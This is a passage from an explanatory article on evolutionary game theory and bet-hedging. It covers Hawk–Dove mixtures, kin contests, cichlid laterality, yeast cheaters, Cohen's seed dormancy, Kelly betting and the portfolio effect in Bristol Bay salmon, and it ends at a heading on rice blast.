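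Maynard Smith and Parker extended the idea to contests with a risk of injury, in which each animal chooses how far it is willing to escalate. If an injury lowers fitness by less than the prize raises it, every animal should escalate to the limit. If it lowers fitness by more, the ESS is again a spread of escalation levels. By their formula, animals accept a 25% risk of serious injury on average when the loss from an injury is three times the gain from the prize, and 17% when it is five times.

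### Coin-tossing individuals or several pure types

A population can play Hawk half the time if it has equal numbers of pure Hawks and pure Doves, or if every animal chooses between the two by coin toss. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and also in a mix of 30% Hawks, 30% Doves and 40% coin-tossers. In a very large population of unrelated animals, selection therefore does not favor any of these arrangements over the others, so the theory predicts how much fighting there will be but not which animals will do it.

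The balance shifts in a small population because an animal cannot fight itself. In a population of five Hawks and five Doves, each Hawk can meet four Hawks and five Doves and earns 0.67 on average, while each Dove can meet five Hawks and four Doves and earns 0.44. Payoffs balance at six Hawks instead of five. If all ten animals instead share one genotype that chooses between Hawk and Dove at random, a mutant that fights more often also gains a relative advantage by hurting its nine rivals. It stops gaining only when the common genotype plays Hawk with a probability of 0.625. With 100 animals, both kinds of population balance at about 51% Hawk.

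Chance births and deaths also push the number of pure Hawks above or below the balance point. Doves do better when there are too many Hawks and Hawks do better when there are too few, but a coin-tosser always gets the average of their payoffs. This steadiness gives the coin-tosser slightly higher long-run growth as long as both pure types persist, for the same reason that a hedging genotype can benefit from changing weather. The effect is small in large populations, which fits the subtle differences that Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith found between the two arrangements.

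With more than two strategies, the stability condition may also fail to show whether a mixture of pure types is stable. In a population of only Hawks and Doves, the share of Hawks can only be too high or too low, and selection pushes it back toward the balance point. With three or more pure types, the shares can circle the balance point. Maynard Smith and Parker warned that if only pure strategies can reproduce and the mixture contains more than two of them, the stability condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable mixture of genotypes, although they thought it a good indicator. Under the replicator equation, however, it is sufficient.

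Genetics also limits how closely a population can match the ESS mixture. In the war of attrition, a single genotype can produce the exponential spread of waiting times if its carriers quit at a constant rate. A sexual population in which each animal inherits a fixed waiting time would need exactly the right proportion of each time, and recombination would keep disrupting those proportions. Maynard Smith and Parker's simulations suggested that such a population gets as close to the ESS as its genetic system allows.

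### Contests between relatives

Individual and population mixing differ much more when opponents are related, as Alan Grafen showed in 1979 with the Hawk–Dove game. Let r be the probability that an opponent carries the same genotype because of common descent, beyond the chance of meeting that genotype at random.

Suppose first that every genotype plays a pure strategy, and that a share h of the population are Hawks. A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability r + (1 − r)h, and a Dove meets a Hawk with probability (1 − r)h. Setting their payoffs equal gives

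h = V/C − r/(1 − r).

Now suppose that each genotype sets a probability of playing Hawk. A rare mutant with probability x, among residents with probability y, earns rE(x,x) + (1 − r)E(x,y). No small change in x pays when

y = (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r).

The table gives both results for V = 2 and C = 4.

| Opponents | r | Hawk play with pure genotypes | Hawk play with a mixing genotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
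| Unrelated | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Cousins | 1/8 | 36% | 39% |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 17% | 30% |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 0% | 17% |

A pure Hawk that meets a relative with its own genotype always fights. Two relatives that share a mixing genotype often play different actions, so one takes the prize and neither is hurt. Aggression therefore does less harm to a mixing genotype. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012) report in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* that Doves take over among pure genotypes once r reaches V/(V + C), one third here, but among mixing genotypes only if r = 1.

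Biologists had expected a shortcut to work in both cases, which was to add r times the relative's payoff to the animal's own and then look for an ESS in the usual way. In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (2000) explains that Grafen's example showed that the shortcut fails for pure strategies, although it happens to give the right answer for mixing ones. For full siblings, the shortcut predicts 17% Hawk play in both cases, but a population of pure types would contain no Hawks. Grafen's model describes asexual clones, but Bergstrom shows that the formula for a rare mutant's payoff also applies to siblings in a sexual species if the mutant gene is dominant.

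Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern after adding a strategy called eavesdropping. Eavesdroppers fight opponents that they saw lose their last contest and avoid those that won. Among unrelated animals, the shares of pure Hawks, Doves and eavesdroppers match the probabilities that a mixing genotype would use. Among relatives, eavesdroppers can take over if each genotype produces only one type, but never if one genotype produces all three.

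### People playing Hawk–Dove

Laboratory experiments can set the payoffs exactly, which field studies cannot. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) ran seven sessions with twelve students and one with ten. Players chose between two neutrally labelled actions, could switch at any moment, and saw their earnings change continuously. Each session had twenty periods of two minutes. Everyone received a baseline of 3, the prize was 12, and the cost of a fight was 18, so the mixed equilibrium was 12/18, or two-thirds Hawk.

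In half the periods, each player faced everyone else in the session. In the other half, the experimenters split the players into two groups and matched each player only with the other group. They did not tell players which arrangement was in use, and the payoff table and screen stayed the same. Theory predicts a mixture in the single population, but with two groups it predicts that one will play only Hawk and the other only Dove. If one group fights slightly more often, the other does better by yielding, which encourages the first to fight still more.

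The players behaved much as predicted. In the single population, the share playing Hawk started near half, because the computer assigned the first moves at random, then rose quickly and settled close to two-thirds. With two groups, play moved clearly towards one group playing Hawk and the other Dove, even though the Doves would earn 3 each and the Hawks 15. In the single population's stable mixture, players earn 5 each, less than the 9 each they would earn if everyone played Dove.

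Because the players were learning rather than reproducing, the experiment tests the logic of the payoffs but not genetic inheritance. It also doesn't show that each player randomised in the same way. Oprea and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Friedman in which convergence on a mixture could not be explained by all players using the same mixed strategy. Those results fit better with players who had different habits or kept adjusting.

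### Digger wasps

Females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* nest in burrows. Most dig and stock their own, but sometimes two females occupy the same burrow. They fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there. In *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979) tested two explanations on detailed records from two North American populations.

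In the first model, some wasps found burrows and others join them, and founders benefit from the company. Founders and joiners should be equally successful at equilibrium, but the data decisively contradicted this model. In the second model, wasps either dig burrows or enter existing ones. Diggers often have to abandon a burrow because it is temporarily unsuitable, and enterers save themselves the work of digging by moving in later. Enterers cannot tell an abandoned burrow from an occupied one, so sharing is an unfortunate side effect.

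A wasp should gain most by entering an existing burrow when few others do so, since enterers depend on burrows that diggers have abandoned. If too many wasps enter, they compete for the few empty burrows and run into other females more often. The model's numerical predictions fitted one of the two populations very well but failed in the other.

The model succeeded in only one of two populations, but its predictions were exact and could have failed in both. The data were good enough to rule out a model, as the rejection of the first one shows. Brockmann and her colleagues also suggested replacing the word "strategy" with "decision", meaning a moment at which an animal commits future time to a course of action. Counting decisions avoids assuming that there are two kinds of wasp.

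### Left- and right-mouthed cichlids

The scale-eating cichlid *Perissodus microlepis* of Lake Tanganyika tears scales from the sides of living fish with a mouth that twists to the left or the right. McKinnon, in *Lessons From Lake Tanganyika's Scale Eating Fish*, describes how the Japanese biologist Michio Hori towed a prey fish behind a boat and caught the scale-eaters that struck it. Those with mouths twisted to the left had attacked from the right, and vice versa. The scales in their stomachs confirmed the pattern, because the pores on a scale show which side of the prey it came from.

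Hori proposed that prey watch the side from which most attacks come, which gives the rarer type an advantage. He reported in 1993 that the more common type changed about every two and a half years. Scars on prey fish showed that the rarer type made more successful bites, and that the advantage switched to the other type when the rare one became common.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only two of the thirteen samples behind the reported swings came close to a statistically significant difference from equal shares. The two types are also not always distinct. More than a tenth of the adults in one set of careful measurements had almost symmetrical mouths, and feeding on scales seems to increase the asymmetry as a fish grows. The asymmetry is partly inherited, but probably not through the single gene that Hori proposed.

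*Dynamics of Laterality in Lake Tanganyika Scale-Eaters Driven by Cross-Predation* (2019) reports a much longer survey, covering two species of scale-eater over 31 years at the lake's southern end. The share of one type stayed almost always between 40% and 60%, with cycles of 3.9 years in *P. microlepis* and 4.1 years in *P. straeleni*. The yearly samples averaged 132 and 57 fish. Samples of 132 from a population split exactly in half would usually fall between about 41% and 59%, so sampling error alone could explain the size of the swings. The regularity of the cycles is evidence that the swings are real. For *P. microlepis*, chance would produce so strong a rhythm less than once in a thousand times.

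The survey also suggested a second possible mechanism besides Hori's. Prey fish are lopsided too, and in the 53 pairs of *P. microlepis* and their victims that divers netted, attackers had mostly fed on prey with the opposite asymmetry to their own (odds ratio about 26). A common type of scale-eater might therefore decline because it reduces the numbers of the prey it catches best, even if the prey never changed their vigilance. Both mechanisms favour the rarer type, and the researchers could not separate them.

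For *Mouth dimorphism in scale-eating cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika advances individual fitness* (2018), researchers from the University of Basel placed cages on the lake bed at a depth of six to nine metres. They stocked the cages with prey and with scale-eaters that were all left-mouthed, all right-mouthed or an even mix of the two. The total numbers were the same in every cage. After three days, prey in the mixed cages had lost more scales on average, and the scale-eaters there were more likely to have scales in their guts.

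The experiment shows that scale-eaters do better in a mixture than among their own type. But no cage contained a small minority, so the evidence that a rare invader has an advantage still comes from Hori's scar counts.

### Yeast that share their sugar

In microbes, experimenters can watch the shares of different types change over many generations. Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by making an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into glucose and fructose. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes a 2009 experiment by Jeff Gore and colleagues. A cell that makes invertase captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar, and the rest diffuses to its neighbours. Gore's team put these producers in competition with "cheater" strains that make no invertase and so avoid the metabolic burden. In most cases the two strains settled into a stable mixture.

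The 1% of sugar that producers keep for themselves matters most when producers are rare, because sugar is then scarce and a small private supply greatly increases growth. When producers are common, sugar is plentiful, so the extra 1% adds little to growth and the cheaters' advantage from not producing matters more. This depends on diminishing returns from sugar. If growth rose in proportion to sugar, the private share would add the same amount of growth at every frequency, and one strain would always win.

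Modellers call this a snowdrift game. Its payoffs have the same order as those in Hawk–Dove with C above V, with cheaters as the Hawks. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes how the cost of the enzyme and the share of sugar the producer keeps determine whether producers dominate, cheaters take over as in the prisoner's dilemma, or both persist. Experimenters can change both values, so the same two strains can end up uniform or mixed.

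In yeast, unlike in Hawks and Doves, the mixture can benefit the population as a whole. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) uses experiments and models to show that a population containing some cheats can outperform one made up only of producers. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of yeast strains are cheats. Whether a mixture maintained by rare advantage is better or worse for the group than a uniform population therefore depends on the game.

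Payoffs can also depend on how crowded the population is. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* reports that sparse yeast cells grow slowly on sucrose because they cannot release enough glucose to feed one another. A population below a minimum size dies out under repeated dilution. The share of producers alone is therefore not enough to predict how the population will change.

Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, tested the effect of density in another yeast. One strain forms snowflake-like clusters that grow more slowly than single cells but sink four to five times as fast. The other remains single-celled and sinks quickly only by sticking to the clusters. Every day they let the cultures settle for seven minutes and transferred only cells from the bottom, so cells had to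 sink fast to be transferred. They ran 15 transfers, or about 60 generations, at four densities, with about five replicate cultures at each.

The single-celled strain declined at every density, and faster when cells were sparse and met fewer clusters. Direct measurements were consistent with this, since fewer single cells reached the bottom of the tube at low density. It is less certain whether the strains would coexist indefinitely. The long-run shares come from curves fitted to 15 days of decline, and the researchers treat them as descriptive summaries, not predictions of an equilibrium. Every culture also began with the same mixture, and showing that rarity protects the single-celled strain would require cultures in which it starts rare and then increases.

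## The view that one genotype should produce several forms

Rare types have an advantage in games like Hawk–Dove, but a drought does the same damage to a plant however many of its neighbours resemble it. When conditions like this vary from year to year and the whole population faces the same ones, the classical theory predicts that a single genotype will take over and its carriers will take several forms.

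### Why the highest geometric mean wins

Suppose the numbers of two asexual genotypes, A and B, multiply each year by factors a and b, which depend on the weather. The ratio of A to B then multiplies by a/b each year. After n years, the logarithm of this ratio equals its starting value plus the sum of the n yearly values of ln a − ln b.

Over many years, each kind of year turns up about as often as its probability implies. If condition k has probability pₖ and a genotype multiplies by fₖ in it, the genotype's average log growth per year approaches

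r = p₁ ln f₁ + p₂ ln f₂ + …

This long-run rate is the logarithm of the geometric mean fitness. On average, the log ratio of the two genotypes' numbers changes each year by the difference between their values of r, so the genotype with the higher r eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2001) gives an example that Lewontin and Cohen published in 1969. A population multiplies by 1.1 in nine years out of ten and by 0.3 in the tenth, which gives an arithmetic mean of 1.02 and a geometric mean of 0.966. After a century its expected size is 7.2 times the starting size, but a population that has the usual ten bad years in that time shrinks to about 3% of its starting size. The expected size is large only because a few populations happen to avoid most of the bad years and become enormous.

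Gillespie (1973), in *Natural selection with varying selection coefficients*, proved the result for two genotypes in an infinitely large population. As the number of years, n, increases, the log ratio of the two genotypes' frequencies approaches a normal distribution. Its mean moves away from zero in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. The probability that the favoured genotype exceeds any given share, such as 99.9%, therefore tends to 1. He also found that the favoured genotype's average time to reach a given share is the same as if its advantage were constant from year to year.

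### From Dempster to Cohen's seeds

Turelli et al. (2001) credit the geneticist Everett Dempster with the first correct analysis of selection that fluctuates over time. In his 1955 model, each individual carries one of two alleles, and all carriers of an allele leave the same number of offspring in a given year. The genotype with the higher geometric mean fitness takes over.

Richard Levins applied the idea to populations with several forms in 1962. According to Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, he plotted each possible form as a point on a graph, with its fitness in one environment on one axis and its fitness in a second environment on the other. The average fitness of a population containing two forms lies on the straight line between their points. If intermediate forms do badly in both environments, this line passes through fitness combinations that no single form can achieve, and one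 of these may have the highest geometric mean.

Levins at first suggested that a genetically mixed population could be an adaptation to uncertainty. However, his graph shows only which mix of forms grows fastest, not whether selection would preserve that mix, so his argument applies better to a single genotype that produces both forms.

The ecologist Dan Cohen worked out the best-known case in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), which concerns an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. Let G be the share of seeds that germinate, s the share of dormant seeds that survive to the next year, and Y the number of seeds each seedling produces in a good year. In the simplest version, seedlings produce nothing in a bad year. The genotype's numbers then multiply by s(1 − G) + GY in a good year and by s(1 − G) in a bad one. If good years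 have probability p, the long-run rate is

r = p ln[s(1 − G) + GY] + (1 − p) ln[s(1 − G)].

Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives the best share of seeds to germinate:

G = (pY − s)/(Y − s).

The table uses p = 0.6, s = 0.5 and Y = 20, for which the formula gives 59%.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
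| 10% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| 59% | 12.0 | 0.205 | 7.3 | 2.36 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 0.025 | 11.4 | 1.34 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A genotype's arithmetic mean fitness is highest when all its seeds germinate, but such a genotype dies out in the first bad year. Rees (1994) points out that a genotype whose seeds never germinate also dies out, because they gradually die in the soil.

If seedlings produce many seeds in good years, G is close to p, the probability of a good year. In the example, the best share is 52% when Y is 3 and 59.8% when Y is 100. If bad years are mild enough, no seeds should stay dormant. In Cohen's model, some should stay dormant only if the harmonic mean of the seedlings' yield (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is below s. If seedlings in the example produced 0.1 seeds each in a bad year, the harmonic mean would be 0.25, and some seeds should stay dormant.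 If they produced 0.4, the mean would be 0.97, and all the seeds should germinate.

### Matching offspring to conditions

The link between G and p is an instance of a more general rule. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, derive it for a genotype that can produce two forms, each of which survives in only one kind of year. Form 1 leaves w₁ offspring in condition 1, form 2 leaves w₂ in condition 2, and each leaves none in the other condition. If a share x of the young take form 1, the long-run rate is

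r = p₁ ln(w₁x) + p₂ ln(w₂(1 − x)).

This is largest when p₁/x = p₂/(1 − x), so the best x equals p₁. The genotype should produce each form as often as that form's condition occurs.

The values of w₁ and w₂ do not affect the ranking of genotypes. Since ln(w₁x) = ln w₁ + ln x, doubling w₁ adds the same amount to the growth rate of every genotype that produces any form 1.

Suppose the wet-year form leaves 10 offspring in a wet year, the dry-year form leaves 3 in a dry year, and each leaves none in the other kind of year. If 30% of years are wet, the wet-year form has the higher expected number of offspring (0.3 × 10 = 3, against 0.7 × 3 = 2.1), but a genotype that produced only that form would die out in the first dry year. The best genotype produces 30% wet-year forms and 70% dry-year forms. It multiplies by 3 in wet years and 2.1 in dry ones, a geometric mean of 2.34, compared with 2.15 for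 a genotype that produces equal numbers of both forms. After a century with 30 wet years, the best genotype would have grown about 3,700 times as much as the other.

In general, the yearly penalty for producing the forms in shares x₁ and x₂ is p₁ ln(p₁/x₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/x₂), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues use it to measure how strongly selection pushes a genotype towards the best mixture. The penalty is slight for small errors. If 30% of years are wet, a genotype that makes 35% wet-year forms loses about 0.6% of growth a year.

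### Kelly's gambler

The same rule had already appeared in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who receives tips on baseball games over a noisy private wire and bets at even money. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. If he stakes everything on every tip, his expected capital after 100 bets is about 83 million times what he started with. But he keeps any money only if all 100 tips are right, which has a probability of less than one in a billion trillion.

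If he instead stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital each time, the logarithm of his capital grows by an average of 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f) per bet. This average is largest when f is 20%. His capital then grows by about 2% per bet, or about 7.5-fold over 100 bets in which 60 tips are right.

A gambler who spreads all his money over the horses in a race does best to bet on each in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the odds, as long as the track takes no cut of the stakes. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) shows that this problem is mathematically the same as the biological model in which only one form can grow in each environment. The horses correspond to conditions, the shares of the gambler's money to the shares of offspring taking each form, and the odds to the offspring numbers w₁ and w₂.

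Cohen's dormant seeds correspond to the money the gambler does not bet. By Kelly's formulas, the best stake on a single bet that pays back Y dollars per dollar with probability p is a fraction (pY − 1)/(Y − 1) of the gambler's capital. This is Cohen's formula with s = 1, the value for seeds that never die in the soil.

Kelly stressed that logarithms enter because they add up over repeated bets, regardless of how the gambler values money. If a gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put each dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. Organisms always reinvest, since this year's offspring are next year's parents. Kelly showed that a gambler who reinvests and follows his rule eventually gets ahead of anyone who divides money in other fixed proportions, and stays ahead. He left open how the rule compares with strategies whose proportions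 change over time.

### The rainfall example

Most organisms in the wrong conditions do badly without failing completely. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) work through such a case in *Bet-hedging*, taken from Seger and Brockmann (1987). Half of all years are dry and half are wet, and every plant meets the same weather. Dry and wet specialists do very well in the years that suit them, while a generalist does fairly well in both. No plant can change its form in response to the weather. The hedging genotype produces 44% dry specialists and 56% wet specialists.

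| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Hedging genotype | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The fitnesses are relative, so values below 1 do not mean that the population is shrinking. A fitness of 1 could stand for 100 seeds and 0.58 for 58. The wet specialist has the highest arithmetic mean fitness and the generalist the lowest, but the hedging genotype has the highest geometric mean, followed by the generalist.

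To derive the 44%, let d be the share of young that become dry specialists. The genotype's fitness is d + 0.6(1 − d) = 0.6 + 0.4d in a dry year and 0.58d + (1 − d) = 1 − 0.42d in a wet one. Its long-run rate is half the sum of the logarithms of these two numbers, and the derivative is zero when

0.4/(0.6 + 0.4d) = 0.42/(1 − 0.42d).

Cross-multiplying gives 0.148 = 0.336d, so d = 0.44. Bergstrom and Lachmann give a general formula for such cases. If dry years have probability p, a is the wet form's fitness in dry years and b is the dry form's fitness in wet years, then

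d = (p − a + ab(1 − p)) / ((1 − a)(1 − b)).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.58, this share is between 0 and 1 only if between 39% and 64% of years are dry. Below that range, the wet specialist alone does better than any mixture of the two forms, and above it the dry specialist does. Within the range, the best mixture is very sensitive to the climate. If the proportion of dry years rose from 50% to 60%, the best share of dry forms would rise from 44% to 83%.

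Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues show that the matching rule still holds for how a genotype divides its reproductive effort among the conditions, even when the proportions of the forms don't match the frequencies of the conditions. Here, half the years are dry, but only 44% of the plants should be dry specialists. Their method would compare the real forms with two imaginary ones, one that survives only in dry years, with a fitness of 1.55, and one that survives only in wet years, with a fitness of 1.63. A population with 64% of the first and 36% of the second would have a fitness of 1 in dry years and 0.58 in wet years, just like the dry specialist. The dry specialist therefore puts 64% of its effort into dry years, and by the same calculation the wet specialist puts 39% of its effort into them. A genotype that produces 44% dry specialists and 56% wet specialists puts 50% of its effort into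 dry years, which equals their frequency.

### Who replaces whom

Each genotype's fitness in a given year does not depend on the other genotypes, so the one with the higher geometric mean fitness wins each contest. The table shows the winner's average yearly gain on the loser and the average time the winner takes to rise from 1% to 99% of the population.

| Winner | Loser | Gain per year | Generations from 1% to 99% |
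| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedging genotype | Dry specialist | 4.4% | 210 |
| Hedging genotype | Wet specialist | 2.7% | 350 |
| Hedging genotype | Generalist | 1.3% | 700 |
| Generalist | Dry specialist | 3.1% | 300 |
| Generalist | Wet specialist | 1.3% | 690 |
| Wet specialist | Dry specialist | 1.7% | 540 |

The hedging genotype can invade a population of any of the others, and none of them can invade a population of hedgers, so it is an ESS among these four genotypes. The population it takes over has one genotype and several forms, so the view that selection ends in one best type is right about genotypes, and the view that diversity wins is right about forms.

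A genotype that changes the mixture does not do better either. A rare mutant that produces only dry specialists does 1/0.776 = 1.288 times as well as the hedgers around it in a dry year and 0.58/0.815 = 0.712 times as well in a wet year. These relative fitnesses average exactly 1, but their product is 0.917, so the mutant loses about 8% of its share every two years. A mutant that produces only wet specialists also has an average relative fitness of exactly 1, and its share falls by about 5% every two years. The generalist's relative fitness averages 0.987, so a genotype that added some generalists to the mixture would also do worse.

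This resembles the Bishop–Cannings theorem for contests. Every form in the best mixture has the same average fitness relative to the population, and no form outside it has a higher average. In Hawk–Dove, however, a rare genotype that produces only one of the forms does as well as the residents, whereas in the rainfall example it declines.

Selection can also lower average fitness, as Gillespie pointed out. Replacing wet specialists with hedgers lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.800 to 0.796, and replacing them with generalists lowers it to 0.785. The ranking also depends on all the plants meeting the same weather. With slightly different numbers, Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, finds that the wet specialist wins if each plant meets wet or dry conditions independently of the others.

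### Why two specialist genotypes do not persist together

A genetic mixture of 44% dry specialists and 56% wet specialists would match the hedging genotype only in its first year, because the proportions then change. A wet year multiplies the ratio of dry to wet specialists by 0.58, and a dry year multiplies it by 1/0.6 = 1.67. One year of each multiplies it by 0.967, whatever the starting proportions, so over many years the wet specialist replaces the dry one.

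The average change in one year seems to show the opposite. Starrfelt and Kokko plot the dry specialist's expected change in share against its current share, and the change is positive below 44% and negative above. This looks like the advantage to rare types that lets Hawks and Doves coexist. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, attributes this pattern to competition for limited places. Doubling the offspring of a rare type nearly doubles its share, but a type that already makes up most of the population gains little from a good year.

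Frank notes that the model does not maintain both genotypes, despite this rare-type advantage. If dry specialists make up 1% of the population, a dry year raises their share to 1.66% and a wet year lowers it to 0.58%. The average is 1.12%, an apparent gain, but after one year of each, in either order, their share is 0.97%. The expected change is zero when dry specialists make up 44% of the population. The best hedging genotype also produces 44% dry forms, because the same equation determines both shares.

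The wet specialist is much less certain to beat the dry specialist than the hedging genotype is to beat the wet specialist. The ratio between the two specialists swings widely from year to year, while the underlying trend is weak. A population of 10,000 that starts with equal numbers of each will usually lose one of them to a run of wet or dry years long before the trend has had its full effect. If we treat the log ratio as a random walk with drift, as Gillespie did, the wet specialist survives about 75% of the time. The same calculation for the hedging genotype against the wet specialist gives more than 99.9%, because the hedger's fitness varies so little. Which hedging strategies selection favours in finite populations remains an open question, according to *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026).

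These results are for asexual or haploid organisms. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues cite work, beginning with a 1963 paper by Haldane and Jayakar, which suggests that a changing environment can maintain several genotypes under certain conditions.

### Two ways to hedge

Biologists call the generalist a conservative bet-hedger and the genotype that makes both specialists a diversified one. Both have a lower arithmetic mean than the wet specialist and a higher geometric mean. An approximation that Frank and others use explains how:

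geometric mean ≈ μ − v/(2μ),

where μ is the arithmetic mean and v is the variance of the genotype's average success from year to year. For the wet specialist, μ = 0.8 and v = 0.04, which gives 0.775. A genotype can afford a somewhat lower μ if it reduces v enough. The approximation works best when v is small, and Frank warns that comparing geometric means without considering how organisms compete can mislead.

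Starrfelt and Kokko split v into two factors, the variance in an individual's success and the correlation in success between individuals of the same genotype. The generalist, which they compare to a bird in the hand, has no variance because each plant gets 0.785 in any year.

The hedging genotype spreads its risk by producing more than one kind of specialist. Each plant still takes as much risk as any other specialist, and the variance for an individual is 0.042, slightly more than the wet specialist's 0.040. But in any year some of the plants have the right form and others the wrong one, so the correlation between their successes is only about 0.01, compared with 1 for a genotype whose plants all succeed or fail together. This reduces v to about 0.0004. The genotype's average success is therefore nearly constant, although the success of individual plants is not.

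Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two kinds of hedging as ends of a continuum, because one genotype can reduce both individual variance and correlation. The hedging genotype has a lower individual variance than the dry specialist's 0.044, and a much lower correlation. However, their strict definition of bet-hedging requires a sacrifice of arithmetic mean fitness. The hedging genotype does not meet it when compared with the dry specialist, because its mean is higher, at 0.796 against 0.790.

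## The view that mixed groups withstand what uniform groups do not

The hedging genotype does well in changing weather because its forms do not all fail in the same year. A group of different genotypes can benefit in the same way. Ecologists and agronomists make this claim about fish stocks, grain fields and meadows. They judge success by the group's total catch, harvest or growth, so a stock can do better by their measure even while some of its types dwindle.

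### How averaging steadies a total

Suppose a field holds n varieties of a crop in equal shares, and each variety's yield varies from year to year with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the yields of any two varieties. The variance of the field's average yield is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

With ten varieties and a correlation of 0.2, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the standard deviation of the field's yield is about 53% of a single variety's. The table gives this percentage for other cases.

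| Varieties | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71% | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 74% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% | 100% |

The variance never falls below ρσ², however many varieties the farmer adds, because mixing cannot protect against a bad summer that hurts them all. Most of the benefit comes from the first few varieties. If one variety does well whenever another fails, two may be enough.

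Ecologists call this the portfolio effect, after the practice of spreading money over many investments. Schindler, Armstrong and Reed (2015), in *The portfolio concept in ecology and evolution*, attribute it to statistical averaging across parts whose performance is weakly or negatively correlated. Averaging does not change the mean yield. A mixture yields more than the average of its parts only if the varieties affect one another or their shares shift towards whichever is doing well.

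### The insurance hypothesis

In *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Productivity in a Fluctuating Environment* (1999), the ecologists Yachi and Loreau used a model to argue that a community with more species has insurance against changing conditions. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* describes the two effects they distinguished, a buffering effect that reduces the swings in the community's output over time and a performance-enhancing effect that raises its average output.

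In a simple model, each species' potential output in a given year is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and no correlation between species. The community's output could be the average over all its species, or the best-suited species could take over each year and produce all of the output.

| Species | Average of all: mean | Average of all: standard deviation | Best takes over: mean | Best takes over: standard deviation |
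| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

If the best species takes over, adding a second species raises mean output by 0.17, but a tenth raises it by only 0.01. Yachi and Loreau found that the strength of the insurance diversity provides depends on how species' responses combine into the community's output, how far out of sync they are, and what form they take. The more widely the responses vary, the fewer species a community needs before its mean output stops rising.

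The performance-enhancing effect is hard to achieve because the best-suited species has to become dominant every time conditions change, while the others survive in case later conditions favor them. In sown grasslands, ecologists have found steadier growth in diverse plots without this rise in average growth.

### Sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay

Several hundred separate populations of sockeye salmon spawn in the rivers and lakes that drain into Bristol Bay, Alaska. To assess the value of this diversity, Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, used more than fifty years of records to estimate how many fish would have returned each year if the stock had been less diverse. The records included the number of returning fish, their ages and when they returned, according to Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity*.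 The Anchorage Daily News (2010) gives the examples of a bay with only fish that spawn after two years at sea and one with only fish suited to cold, wet years.

The researchers concluded that annual salmon returns would vary 2.2 times as much if they came from a single homogeneous population. The portfolio formula would give that figure for equal-sized populations with an average correlation of about 0.2. The effect on fishing is larger, because managers close the fishery only in very poor years. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that a uniform stock might force a closure every two or three years, while the real stock is expected to force one every 20 or 30 years. Even if returns followed a bell curve, swings 2.2 times as wide would turn a once-in-25-years closure into one about every five years. The researchers' model gives a tenfold increase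 in closures.

The benefit of diversity is measured against a uniform stock that exists only in the model, so the result depends on how the model represents that stock. Anderson, Cooper and Dulvy (2013), in *Ecological prophets*, point out that a widely used measure of the portfolio effect assumes that a population's variance grows with the square of its average size. Small and large populations then fluctuate equally in proportion to their size, so the average small population can represent one large one. If the variance instead grows with the average size to the power 1.8, a population 100 times as large has proportional swings only 63% as wide, merely because it is bigger. For 100 equal populations with a correlation of 0.2, the benefit of diversity would then fall from a factor of 2.2 to 1.4.

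Similar evidence comes from eelgrass, a marine plant. The ecologist Jay Stachowicz told Science News that genetically more diverse patches had recovered from disaster faster than less diverse ones.

### Rice varieties and blast disease

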